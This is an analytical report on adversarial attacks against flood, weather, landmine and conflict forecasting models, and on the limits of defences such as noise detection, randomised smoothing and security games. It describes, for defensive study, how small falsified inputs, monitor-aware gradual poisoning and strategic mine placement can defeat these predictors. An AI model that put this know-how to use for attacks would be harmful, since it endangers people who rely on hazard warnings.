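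An attacker can cause a false alarm by changing a single gauge. The program would reject a wildly high reading, but a reading of just over 110 mm raises the average that the program uses to check the other gauges. The program then rejects all four accurate readings and replaces each with about 35 mm, which raises the predicted risk to 52%. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this false alarm, but the attacker could still hide the flood by changing two gauges.

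Models that resist one kind of attack often fail against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the testers counted the worst result for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

A real test would cover many past days and report flood days separately. If it used 500 calm days and 20 flood days, an attack that hid half the floods and caused no false alarms would lower the share of correct decisions across all days by only about 2 percentage points.

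To check the attacks themselves, the tester should also let them change every input without limit. An attack that still can't cross the threshold is probably faulty. The limits in the threat model explain the failure with one gauge on the flood day, so that failure doesn't suggest a faulty attack.

**Retraining.** Suppose the developers retrain the model after another rainy season, and the weight of the upstream gauge rises from 0.04 to 0.05. The rejected reading now matters more, and if the predicted risk on the flood day is still 60%, the budget for concealment falls from 6.2 mm to just over 5 mm. The old test result no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the defence and the forecasts may have become more accurate. The same applies if someone changes the screening rule or the 20% threshold.

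## Detection, cross-checks and guarantees

Agencies that rely on someone else's forecasts cannot retrain the model, and even a retrained model resists only some attacks. Forecasting centres can also check the data for tampering before running the model, and anyone who receives a forecast can compare it with another.

### Looking for extra noise

A perturbation usually makes a weather grid slightly noisier. If the natural errors have variance σ² and the attacker adds independent noise with variance s², the total variance is σ² + s². Imgrund and colleagues tried to detect this rise with a chi-square test, which checks whether a sample varies more than expected. They gave the defender ideal conditions, with a natural variance that is constant and known exactly. For each attack on GenCast, they estimated the least noise that would produce an extreme forecast, and then the probability that the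 test would detect it.

| Attack method | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| Older method for robots | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Older method for image generators | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

The older methods are easier to detect because they need far more noise to produce an extreme forecast.

The test misses the newer attack because the sample is too small. A variance measured from n independent values varies by chance, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/n). For one weather variable at 65,160 grid points, that is 0.55%. The attacks on wind and temperature needed about 0.08% added noise. If this figure is the rise in the standard deviation of the total noise, the variance rises by 0.16%, less than a third of the chance variation. If it is the size of the perturbation relative to the natural errors,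 the variance rises by less than one part in a million, which is too little to detect with any realistic sample.

Under the first of these readings, a defender might do better by testing all five million values in the grid together. If the values were independent, the chance variation would be only 0.063%, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on untouched grids would detect the attack about four times in five. However, errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the values contain much less information than independent ones would. The defender would also need to know the natural variance to within about a tenth of a percent, and Imgrund and colleagues point out that it is neither constant nor precisely known.

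The reported percentages show that the new attack is much harder to detect than the older ones, but not how often a weather centre would detect it. That depends on the false-alarm rate the centre accepts, and Imgrund and colleagues do not give the rate they chose. Extra noise can only make this test more likely to raise an alarm, so its alarm rate under attack should be at least as high as its false-alarm rate. The 0.20% for rain therefore implies a false-alarm rate of 0.20% or less, which would mean at most one or two false alarms a year with a forecast every 12 hours. A centre willing to accept three a month could set the rate at 5%, and would then detect at least 5% of the attacks. The percentages may also measure something else, such as the share of attacks whose average effect crosses the test's threshold.

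### Other signs of tampering

A test that measures only the amount of noise does not account for its pattern. Suppose each of the 100 inputs to the earlier predictor, which has weights of size 0.2, normally differs from its expected value by an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If an attacker moves every input by 0.2 in the direction that raises the predicted risk, the average squared difference rises from 1 to 1.04. A variance test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects the attack about 9% of the time.

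A defender who knows the weights can instead reverse the sign of each difference that has a negative weight, then add up all the differences. The attack shifts this sum by 20, twice its standard deviation, and a test with the same false-alarm rate detects it about 64% of the time. One failed test therefore does not prove that an attack is undetectable. But a real storm that is worse than expected shifts the sum in the same direction, so this test would raise false alarms just when a hazard was developing. Imgrund and colleagues see the same problem with anomaly detection in general, because extreme weather is anomalous by definition.

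Proving that no test can detect an attack requires a theory that covers every possible test. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) considers an attacker who sees a sample of normally distributed values and, for each value, either shifts it by a fixed amount or leaves it alone. He works out how the size and number of the changes determine whether any test can detect them. His thresholds do not apply directly to GenCast because they assume independent values with a known distribution, and weather grids do not meet those assumptions.

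Checking inputs for physical consistency might work better. Winds and pressures depend on each other, and the GenCast attack did not constrain its perturbations to preserve such relationships. But real measurements also violate them slightly because of instrument errors, so a strict check would raise false alarms. An attacker who knows about the check can also include it in the optimisation. Arif and colleagues did something similar when they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring grid cells.

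Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF, recommend monitoring anyway. They suggest comparing each grid with earlier ones and each station with its surroundings, and argue that even an imperfect check limits what an attacker can do. This is usually true if the check only alerts a forecaster, but one that replaces data automatically can help the attacker, as in the invented flood predictor, where the screening program threw out the one accurate gauge.

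### Uncertainty estimates

Operators could pass doubtful cases to a person if each prediction came with a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo dropout to measure uncertainty in classifying images of landmines and other ordnance. The method runs each image through a network 100 times, each time randomly switching off about a tenth of the units in one layer. The average output is the prediction, and the variance across the runs is the uncertainty.

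They used a public set of simulated images in four classes: grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. The network classified every unaltered test image correctly. Lekhak and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a single image of a grenade:

| Attack | Budget (ε) | Classification | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Correct | 0.222 |
| One gradient step | 0.001 | Wrong | 0.278 |
| One gradient step | 0.01 | Wrong | 0.434 |
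| One gradient step | 0.05 | Wrong | 0.555 |
| PGD | 0.02 | Wrong | 2.454 |
| PGD | 0.03 | Wrong | 5.614 |

The network's uncertainty rose 11-fold and 25-fold under PGD, which would be easy to notice. Under the smallest one-step attack, the network was wrong but its uncertainty was barely higher than for the original image. An unattacked but noisy training image had an uncertainty of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to flag the one-step attacks would also flag ordinary noisy images.

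The high values under PGD may reflect the size of the network's raw scores rather than uncertainty. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so these figures presumably come from the raw scores, which vary more when they are larger. If an attack doubles every signal entering the last layer, the variance from dropout quadruples, even if the network now assigns the wrong class a higher probability.

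None of the attacks was designed to keep the uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a variance penalty to the objective and average the gradient over many dropout patterns, which is the usual way around a random defence. Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work against every attack, and call for tests on real images. Their network identifies objects in existing photographs, so the study is only indirect evidence about maps that estimate risk in unsurveyed fields.

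For weather forecasts, the equivalent measure is the spread of an ensemble. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that an unusually wide spread could indicate low confidence. But the attack on GenCast optimised each perturbation over many draws of random noise, which favours changes that shift all the forecasts in the same direction. Such changes don't necessarily widen the spread.

### Comparing forecasts

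A forecasting centre can run a physics-based model as a check whenever a learned model predicts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues consider this insufficient for two reasons. First, if an attacker hides a storm, the learned model predicts ordinary weather and the centre doesn't run the check. Second, a disagreement between the models does not prove an attack, because learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones.

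The first objection applies only to selective checks. ECMWF already runs both learned and physics-based models, so it can compare every forecast, but a centre that adopted a learned model to avoid the cost of running a physics-based one can't make that comparison.

It is hard to tell from a disagreement with a physics-based model whether a prediction has been tampered with, because attacks are presumably rare. Mahendran and colleagues know of none on an operational system. Suppose that one in 1,000 predictions of extreme weather results from an attack, and that the physics-based model contradicts all of those and 30% of the genuine ones. It would then contradict about 300 genuine predictions for each attack. A disagreement would give a forecaster reason to look again, but it would be very weak evidence of tampering.

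Agencies can still reduce the harm without knowing which forecast is wrong. If they act when either forecast crosses the threshold, an attacker must fool both models to hide a storm but only one to fake a storm. If they wait for both, the reverse is true. In the hypothetical example, where a hidden storm causes a loss of 90 and a false alarm a loss of 10, acting on either forecast is usually safer. The first trigger in the Malagasy Red Cross plan already uses this rule.

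This protection depends on how independent the forecasts are. The centres share many satellites, and two models that start from the same falsified grid may both go wrong. The comparison also gives little protection against attacks that exploit the atmosphere's real sensitivity, because an accurate physics-based model would predict the same false storm.

Mahendran and colleagues argue that attacking a physics-based model directly would take too much time and money, because the perturbation is much harder to compute than for a learned model. This may overstate the difficulty, since weather centres already compute gradients of simplified physics-based models for data assimilation, and a perturbation found on a learned model might also work on a physics-based one.

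### Trusted data sources

For military and space operations, Imgrund and colleagues recommend using only trusted and carefully validated measurements. They expect this to make forecasts less accurate, but do not estimate by how much.

The accuracy a country loses by excluding satellite data it distrusts depends on whose data it excludes. Suppose that 100 satellites contribute equally and their errors are independent, so that the error of the combined estimate is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of satellites used. Excluding the three Chinese satellites would raise that error by about 1.5%, while excluding the 49 American ones would raise it by 40%. These figures are rough, because satellites differ in value and data assimilation also uses a short forecast, but they suggest that a European centre could do without Chinese data much more easily than without American data.

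An attacker may also compromise a trusted source without its operator noticing. Encryption protects readings in transit to the centre, but it doesn't stop staff or a government from falsifying them at the source. A less drastic option is to use all the data for the main forecast and run a second forecast from trusted data alone. A large difference between the two would show that the main forecast depends on the less trusted sources, although good data from those sources would often cause a difference too.

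### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a model's output by more than a stated amount, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard result for classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

Take a model that predicts whether a storm will strike a city. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the model on each copy, and uses the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gives that answer, no perturbation shorter than

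R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change it. The length of a perturbation is √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28.

The proof relies on the fact that a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the perturbation's length. Cohen and colleagues find the most vulnerable model that gives the same p. In that model, the boundary between the two answers is flat, at right angles to the perturbation, and σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. When the cloud has moved that far, half the copies are on the wrong side. They also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

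With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. A perturbation that moves 100 inputs by 0.2 each has a length of √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A radius of 2 at p = 0.9 would require σ = 1.56, which is more than the ordinary variation in the inputs. Running the model more often would not help much. Even if 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 all gave the same answer, the operator could be 99.9% confident of a radius of only about 0.95.

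A small radius can reflect a real weakness. For a linear model, the guarantee is exact. In the 100-input example, a 2% risk has a radius of 0.85 against a 10% threshold. This corresponds to moving each input by 0.085, the smallest budget that crosses the threshold.

Noise also makes the model less accurate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of images against perturbations of length 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For length 2, the figures were 19% and 57%. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each brightness value by about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale.

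Randomized smoothing is least suited to tiny changes spread over a large grid. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest change to each input that smoothing can guarantee protection against shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that noise strong enough to protect every possible model against a fixed change per pixel must eventually hide the information in the image as the number of pixels grows.

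If a perturbation changes each of the five million values in a GenCast grid by 0.25% of the background error, its length is about 5.6 background errors. At p = 0.9, a guarantee covering this perturbation would need smoothing noise 4.4 times as large as the background error. If that error is 1 °C, the noise would be 4.4 °C at every point. This is about a fifth of the standard deviation of global temperature, and roughly the noise level at which FourCastNet's track for Hurricane Florence became less accurate. If the limit in the GenCast study instead refers to the rise in total noise, the smoothing noise would have to exceed 100 °C.

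Interval bound propagation is another option for small models. It tracks the range of values that each layer could produce from any input within the budget. For a linear model, this gives the earlier formula ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) exactly. In deep networks, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless, unless developers train the network to keep them narrow. The method would be easier to apply to a flood model with a few gauges than to a global weather model.

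### Guarantees for numerical forecasts

For a forecast of wind speed or rainfall, the operator averages the model's outputs for the noisy copies of the input instead of counting votes. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) describes this as a way to make an existing model less sensitive where its output changes most sharply with the input, without retraining it.

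Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, calculate how far an attacker can move the average. If the individual outputs have variance C and the operator can tolerate a change of t, the guaranteed radius is

R = σ√(ln(1 + t²/C)).

Suppose the average forecast for a cyclone is 130 km/h and the aid programme releases money at 119 km/h, so t = 11 km/h. If σ = 0.25 and the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 km/h, the radius R is 0.33. Zhang and Frank improve on this by also estimating the slope of the averaged forecast. If a constant slope explains all the variation, R rises to 0.55.

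They tested the improved method on 100 images of rotated digits, where the model had to estimate the angle. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average radius was 0.210, compared with 0.120 for an earlier smoothing method. PGD typically succeeded only with perturbations about 3.4 times as long as the guaranteed radius, so the guarantees were cautious for most images, but for two of the 100 it succeeded inside the radius. C and the slope are estimated from random samples, and Zhang and Frank's confidence limits are approximate, so a small share of the guarantees can be wrong.

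A search of research papers found no certified model for predicting weather, floods, wildfires, landmines or violence. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) provides guarantees for general probabilistic forecasts, and *TrajRS* (2026) provides them for predictions of pedestrians' paths. The closest work on a hazard is *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to a classifier that identifies gases from laser measurements. The classifier detects gases already in the air rather than predicting a danger.

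### What a guarantee leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not make a model secure. A certificate shows that nearby inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. For example, a flood model that always predicts "no flood" would have an unlimited certified radius and miss every flood.

A falsified input can also get a certificate. If an attacker lowers the gauge readings until the model predicts no flood, the certificate may show only that further small changes would not alter this false prediction. The certificate is useful if the operator knows the largest change the attacker can make. If the certified radius around the received input exceeds that limit, the true input lies within the radius and would have given the same prediction. Such a limit is hard to know for a satellite or a rain gauge. Cullen and colleagues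 add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, so operators should not publish them.

The budget must also suit the attack. In the earlier example of 10,000 fields, 130 had a report of a mine explosion. Deleting one of these reports changes the standardised input by about 8.8, far more than a radius of 0.32, so smoothing with small random noise offers no protection against the deletion.

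### Bounds on how often an attack could succeed

Developers can limit the share of cases in which an attack would succeed, instead of certifying each prediction. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) does this for support vector regression and related methods. The model predicts a band of values, such as a river level between 3 and 4 metres. Around each data point, the researchers draw a region containing every change the attacker could make. The adversarial risk is the probability that a new point's region lies partly outside the band.

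Developers can estimate this risk by counting the training points whose regions extend outside the band and those that touch its edge during training. The first group shows how often the model already fails, and the second shows how closely it has fitted the training data. A formula converts the count into lower and upper limits on the risk, so no separate test data is needed.

Campi and colleagues illustrate the method on 500 artificial data points, with limits on the adversarial risk that hold with 99.99% confidence. For a model trained without regard to attacks, the count was 24 and the limits were 1.6% and 11%. Training on a few altered copies of each point made the band 13% wider and reduced the count to 7, which lowered the upper limit to 5.5%. The limits cover every change in the region, although training used only a few of them.

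The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. Successive days of weather are not independent, and unsurveyed districts on a landmine map can differ greatly from cleared ones. The limit also applies only to the average risk over all cases. If a river floods on 4% of days, a model could miss every flood and still have a risk below 5.5%, so developers would need a separate limit for flood days, based on far fewer data points.

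## Landmine and violence predictors when armed groups respond

The defences described so far assume that an attacker changes the data while the hazard stays the same. They do not address strategic adaptation, in which an armed group changes the hazard, for example by laying mines where a model predicts little risk.

### How landmine risk models work

*RELand*, the Colombian risk map, is trained on the results of demining. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used 15 municipalities in the department of Antioquia that had been demined and were officially free of mines. They labelled a cell as mined if it overlapped an area where deminers had confirmed a hazard or found mines, and as clear otherwise. Many earlier studies treated any place without a reported incident as clear, even if nobody had searched it. Each cell has 70 features, including altitude, rainfall, distances to roads, schools and coca crops,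 and past mine incidents reported by civilians and soldiers.

Past incidents predict mine locations well. A simple model that Dulce Rubio and colleagues gave only the distance to the nearest incident scored a mined cell above a clear cell about 86% of the time, compared with 93% for *RELand*. On average, the simple model ranked 227 clear cells above each mined one, while *RELand* ranked 132 above it. In five municipalities of another department, Bolívar, *RELand* still ranked cells well overall, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which depends heavily on false alarms, fell from 29% to 10%. A network that used only the distance to past incidents reached 13% there.

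A model that relies on past incidents fails where nobody has reported any. To reduce this reliance, Dulce Rubio and colleagues split the training cells into an "easy" group, where incidents and mines coincide, and a "hard" group, where they do not. They then used invariant risk minimisation, which minimises

the sum over both groups of [ L + λ × (slope of L as the model's outputs are scaled up)² ],

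where L is the ordinary loss in that group and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero when rescaling the outputs would not improve the fit, so the penalty discourages rules that suit only one group.

With this method, the seven features that describe past incidents made up 21% of the total feature importance, down from 26% with ordinary training. But one of them, the number of incidents within 500 metres, rose from 5.5% to 11.3%. A single false or missing report changes that number, so a method that helps a model cope with new regions may leave it just as exposed to false reports, or more exposed.

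Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues (2024) built *Desk-AId*, a similar system for Afghanistan, using records of 12,098 hazardous areas but none of land confirmed as clear. They therefore assumed that certain points outside the hazardous areas were clear. When they drew these points at random from the whole country, their best model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.9. On points within 5 km of a known hazard, the same model scored only 0.49 to 0.57, little better than guessing.

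Adding nearby points to the training data helped, and accuracy reached 92% in the best case. But in a remote area left out of training, the best model scored a mined point above a clear one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model rated 71% of that area as high or very high risk. The 92% is therefore a poor guide to how well Desk-AId would work on unexplored land.

RestoreAI works on a smaller scale. Kischelewski, Guedj and Wahl (2025), in *RestoreAI*, use the positions of mines that deminers have already found to predict where the rest are, since soldiers often lay mines in rows. The system works as follows:

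1. Group mines that lie close together.
2. Fit a line or curve through each group.
3. Estimate the risk in each 25-metre square from its distance to the line and its position along it.
4. Combine the risks from all the lines as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, so that risks of 30% and 20% give 44%.
5. Repeat as deminers find more mines.

In a simulated clearance of one region with 37 mines, the best version found them all after clearing 72% of the squares, while clearing row by row took 95%, so the best version took 24% less time. The evidence is limited because the dataset has 203 mines from a single conflict, and the simulation assumes every square takes equally long to clear.

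*Continuous Learning for AI-Informed Landmine Risk Assessment* (2026) compares six ways to run and update a risk map during operations, using records from Colombia. In the method that worked best, which was also one of the simplest, teams survey the places with the highest predicted risk and developers retrain the model on the results after each round. With a budget for half the possible surveys, this method found 98.7% of the contamination on average.

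### From risk scores to clearance priorities

Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, describes how *RELand* turns its scores into a work plan. Teams cannot easily move between scattered cells, so the program gives extra credit for choosing neighbours. The benefit of choosing two cells with risks r₁ and r₂ at a distance d is

r₁ + r₂ + 2√(r₁r₂) × e^(−λd),

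where λ here sets how fast the extra credit falls with distance.

Suppose a team can clear two cells. Two distant cells with risks of 0.5 have a benefit of 1.0. Two adjacent cells with risks of 0.3 have a benefit of 1.14 if the distance factor is 0.9, so the program chooses them. If someone lowers the score of one adjacent cell to 0.1, the benefit of the pair falls to 0.71 and the program drops both from the plan. An attacker who hides one field can thus also delay clearance of the field next to it.

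Deminers in Colombia have found three mines in an area that *RELand* prioritised, and in Afghanistan the system has identified 81 areas for clearance. These results show that organisations use the model, but not how accurate it is, because Dulce Rubio does not compare them with what teams would have found without it.

### Forecasts of violence

Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run VIEWS, the best-known public system for forecasting violence. Every month it forecasts the number of deaths in fighting that involves a state, up to three years ahead. It makes these forecasts for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for grid cells about 55 km across. Its most important input is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's (UCDP) record of past violence, which draws heavily on news reports. Other inputs describe population, politics and geography.

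Violence predictors forecast continuing wars much better than new ones, because recent fighting is the best sign of more fighting. Mueller and Rauh (2022) call predicting new wars the hard problem of conflict prediction. They use the topics of newspaper articles to estimate the risk in countries that have been at peace. The topics improve these estimates, but they make the forecast depend on what journalists choose to write.

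### Inputs an armed party could influence

| Input | Used by | How an armed party could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, altitude, rainfall | *RELand* (all three), Desk-AId (the first two) | Hardly at all |
| Roads and buildings on a public map | *RELand*, Desk-AId | False edits, since volunteers maintain the map |
| Reports of mine incidents | *RELand* | False reports, or pressure on witnesses |
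| Positions of mines found | RestoreAI | Changing where it lays mines |
| Records of clashes and deaths | Desk-AId, VIEWS | False claims, or keeping journalists out |

Some of these routes work only when developers update the data. For features that change over time, such as population and coca crops, *RELand* uses data only up to 2012. A false map edit made today would not affect that dataset, but the dataset also becomes less accurate every year.

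Kischelewski and colleagues state that they have not tested RestoreAI on adversarial examples, which they warn could produce extremely high or low risk predictions. They recommend both testing and training future versions on such examples. The *RELand* and Desk-AId studies report no such tests either, and VIEWS does not appear to have a published one. *RELand*'s tests in another department measure only how well it predicts risk in unfamiliar places.

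### A game with two sites

Each month an armed group mines either a road or a footpath, and a clearance team has time to search only one before people use both. The table gives invented figures for the expected casualties.

| | Group mines the road | Group mines the path |
|---|---|---|
| Team searches the road | 0 | 3 |
| Team searches the path | 6 | 0 |

In past records, the group chose the road 80% of the time. Searching the road leaves 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 expected casualties a month, while searching the path leaves 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The team should search the road as long as the predicted chance of finding mines there is above one third.

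The group can falsify the data by suppressing reports. It still mines the road 80% of the time, but the model predicts only 20%. The team then moves to the path, and expected casualties rise from 0.6 to 4.8. If adversarial training keeps the prediction at 40% or higher despite the missing reports, the team stays on the road and expected casualties remain at 0.6.

**Strategic adaptation.** The group notices that the team always searches the road, so it mines only the path, and casualties rise to 3 a month. Adversarial training does not help, because the inputs are not falsified. It can even do harm by training the model to limit the effect of reports. When accurate reports of mines on the path arrive, the model may still put the risk on the road at 40%, which keeps the team on the road.

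Retraining on new data does not solve the problem if the group keeps adapting. Once the model learns about the path, the team moves there and the group returns to the road, which causes 6 casualties. If the group keeps switching to the route the team has left, casualties alternate between 3 and 6, an average of 4.5.

The team can do better by choosing at random where to search. If it searches the road with probability 2/3 and the path otherwise, the group causes 2 casualties on average whether it mines the road (6 × 1/3) or the path (3 × 2/3), so it gains nothing by switching. But random searching makes less use of a good prediction. If the group kept its old habits, searching only the road would leave 0.6 casualties on average instead of 2. With these numbers, random searching is better only if the chance that the group will adapt is above 58%.

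Real armed groups cannot always move their mines so freely. Dulce Rubio and colleagues note that groups in Colombia used mines to protect coca crops, laboratories and smuggling routes. The model may fail to predict a mine laid in a place of no value to the group, but that mine protects nothing. Mines already in the ground stay where they are, so strategic adaptation matters more during a conflict than for old minefields.

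### Formal models of an opponent who responds

The two-site problem is a security game, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. The defender looks for the mix of actions that gives the defender the best result, assuming the attacker makes the best reply. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using ARMOR, a program based on such games, to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols.

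Strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues introduced in 2016, focuses on the cost of changing an input. A person facing a classifier f changes their features from x to x′ in order to maximise

f(x′) − cost of changing x to x′.

An armed group will change a feature the predictor uses only if the better score is worth the effort. Suppressing a report is easy, but moving a coca laboratory is hard, so a predictor that relies on features that are hard to change is harder to game. When a group moves its mines, it also changes the actual hazard, which the original theory treats as fixed.

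Performative prediction, a theory that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues published in 2020, covers cases where a forecast changes what it predicts. Let D(θ) be the data that result when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The developer wants to minimise the average loss on D(θ), but has seen only data produced in response to earlier models.

Suppose the model predicts that a share x of mines will be on the road, and the group responds by putting a share 0.9 − 0.5x there. If the model first predicts 80%, the group puts 50% there. Retraining changes the prediction to 50%, and the group moves to 65%. After the next retraining it moves to 57.5%, and the values converge to 60%, where the forecast is correct. If the group responds three times as strongly, with a share of 1.5 − 1.5x, the forecast swings further each time until it alternates between 0% and 100%. Perdomo and colleagues prove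 that repeated retraining converges if the response is weak enough, which for squared error means that a change in the forecast must produce a smaller change in behaviour.

An attacker may care less about the forecast than about what the defender does with it. Naveiro (2021), in *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, considers a defender who forecasts a quantity, chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, and monitors whether the forecasts still fit the data. For each new observation, the monitor computes a ratio H, the observation's probability under the current model divided by its probability under an alternative. It then updates a running score:

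V today = H today × min(1, V yesterday).

If H is 0.5 on three days in a row, V falls from 1 to 0.125. The defender investigates when V drops below a threshold, so the attacker looks for false data that make the wrong action seem best while keeping V as high as possible.

Naveiro tested this on a simulated supermarket deciding how much stock to order for a weekend. The attacker wanted to reduce the order from 136 units to 116. The smallest change in the sales data that achieved this lowered V enough to trigger the monitor. An attack designed around the monitor reduced sales gradually over three weekends and escaped detection. A small perturbation is thus not always the hardest to detect. In a violence forecast, the equivalent would be a slow decline in recorded clashes, which looks like a conflict ending.

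The test favours the attacker, who knows the defender's model, data and preferences. It also covers only commercial examples. Naveiro assumes that the attacker plans every change in advance, whereas a real attacker and defender would keep reacting to each other.

### Evidence that armed groups adapt

The conflict over roadside bombs in Iraq is a well-documented case of adaptation. When US forces jammed the radio signals that set off bombs, insurgents used wires, pressure plates and infrared sensors more often. US forces then mounted a heated decoy, called Rhino, on a pole in front of their vehicles to trigger the infrared sensors early. Bomb makers adjusted their aim to hit the vehicle behind the decoy, and a later version of Rhino had an adjustable-length pole.

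Attackers also change targets. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied terrorist attacks before and after governments introduced new security measures. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Stronger protection for US embassies reduced attacks on the buildings, while assassinations of officials outside them rose.

These cases are strong evidence that armed groups respond to measures they can see, but none of those measures was a predictive model. The decoys and jamming in Ukraine also differ because they deceive sensors without moving a hazard.

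The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) *Newsletter* (2025) reports new mine contamination or incidents in 46 Colombian municipalities that had no such problem before and in 27 areas of the country formerly declared free of mines. It also describes a growing use of drones to drop explosives, which a model trained on buried mines would not predict. UNMAS does not link the spread of mines to any risk model, and disputes between armed groups are a more likely cause.

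Whatever its cause, the spread of mines is a problem for models like *RELand*, which learn what safe land looks like from municipalities declared free of mines. If a group lays new mines in one of these municipalities, the label "clear" becomes wrong.

An armed group can adapt to a model without access to it by watching where clearance teams go, but access would make adaptation faster. Kischelewski and colleagues warn that someone who stole RestoreAI could use it to choose places where it was unlikely to predict mines. They recommend keeping the system away from the public, and they withheld the country's name and moved the mines' coordinates to another part of the globe. Dulce Rubio and colleagues also keep their interactive risk map private, but they have released the dataset and code, so a capable group could probably build a similar map. Cirillo and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure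 exists to prevent malicious use of such technology.

### Learning the truth during a conflict

A clearance organisation may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right, while a weather forecaster finds out within days. Kischelewski and colleagues cite a typical clearance rate of 60 square metres per deminer per day. A team of ten would need about 417 working days to clear one of *RELand*'s cells completely, but one day for one of RestoreAI's much smaller squares. Surveys can rule out much of the land sooner, but only if teams can reach it. Mine Action Review's *Colombia Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) describes suspected areas whose size nobody has determined because of insecurity and lack of access.

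Armed groups are often still active on the land that teams cannot reach, so developers have the fewest labels for the places where strategic adaptation is most likely.

Updating a model during operations keeps it current but can reinforce its mistakes. If teams always survey the places with the highest predicted risk, they seldom visit those with low predictions and may not notice that a group has started to mine them. Organisations can set aside some surveys for places chosen at random, though this leaves less time for places with higher predicted risk. Suppose a group has mined 100 of 10,000 cells with low predicted risk. Fifty random surveys of those 10,000 cells have about a 40% chance of finding at least one mined cell, and 200 have about an 87% chance.

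Retraining also gives an opponent more chances to poison the data. Kischelewski and colleagues acknowledge that RestoreAI cannot detect poisoning, and suggest checking new data for anomalies against trusted data. This is difficult during a conflict, because a real change in tactics is also an anomaly. An automatic filter that rejects unusual reports would remove the first accurate reports of mines in a new place. Developers could instead keep such reports out of training until a survey team has checked them, while still warning people in the area.

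Records of violence can be wrong without anyone falsifying them, because some clashes go unreported. Suppose 40 clashes take place in a district one month and journalists report 80% of them, or 32. The next month there are 60 clashes, but many journalists have fled and the rest report only 40%, or 24. The recorded number has fallen by a quarter even though the number of clashes has risen by half. A model trained on these records would probably forecast a further decline. An armed group can produce the same effect deliberately by keeping journalists out.

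Weidmann (2016) compared press-based records of violence in Afghanistan with the US military's log. The press-based records were more likely to include an attack if the area had mobile phone coverage. Comparing independent sources can show where records are incomplete, but armies seldom publish their logs during a war. Mine records may have similar gaps. Colombia's records of landmine incidents come from reports by civilians and soldiers, so places where neither group goes will appear safer than they are.

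### What defence programmes have found

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called GARD in 2019 to develop defences against adversarial examples. Its main public results are testing tools and datasets. They include Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patterns. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used software library. These resources make it easier to detect weak defences, but GARD did not produce a general defence that would protect a hazard-risk predictor.

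A later DARPA programme, SABER, concentrates on testing systems in realistic military conditions. DARPA launched it in 2025 to build a team that would attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles by combining physical, electronic and adversarial methods. The programme grew out of a concern that armed forces had no established way to test such systems once they were in use.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the US research organisation RAND, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to US military systems than academic work implied. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of the system and a practical way to alter its inputs, and could often get the same result more cheaply by other means.

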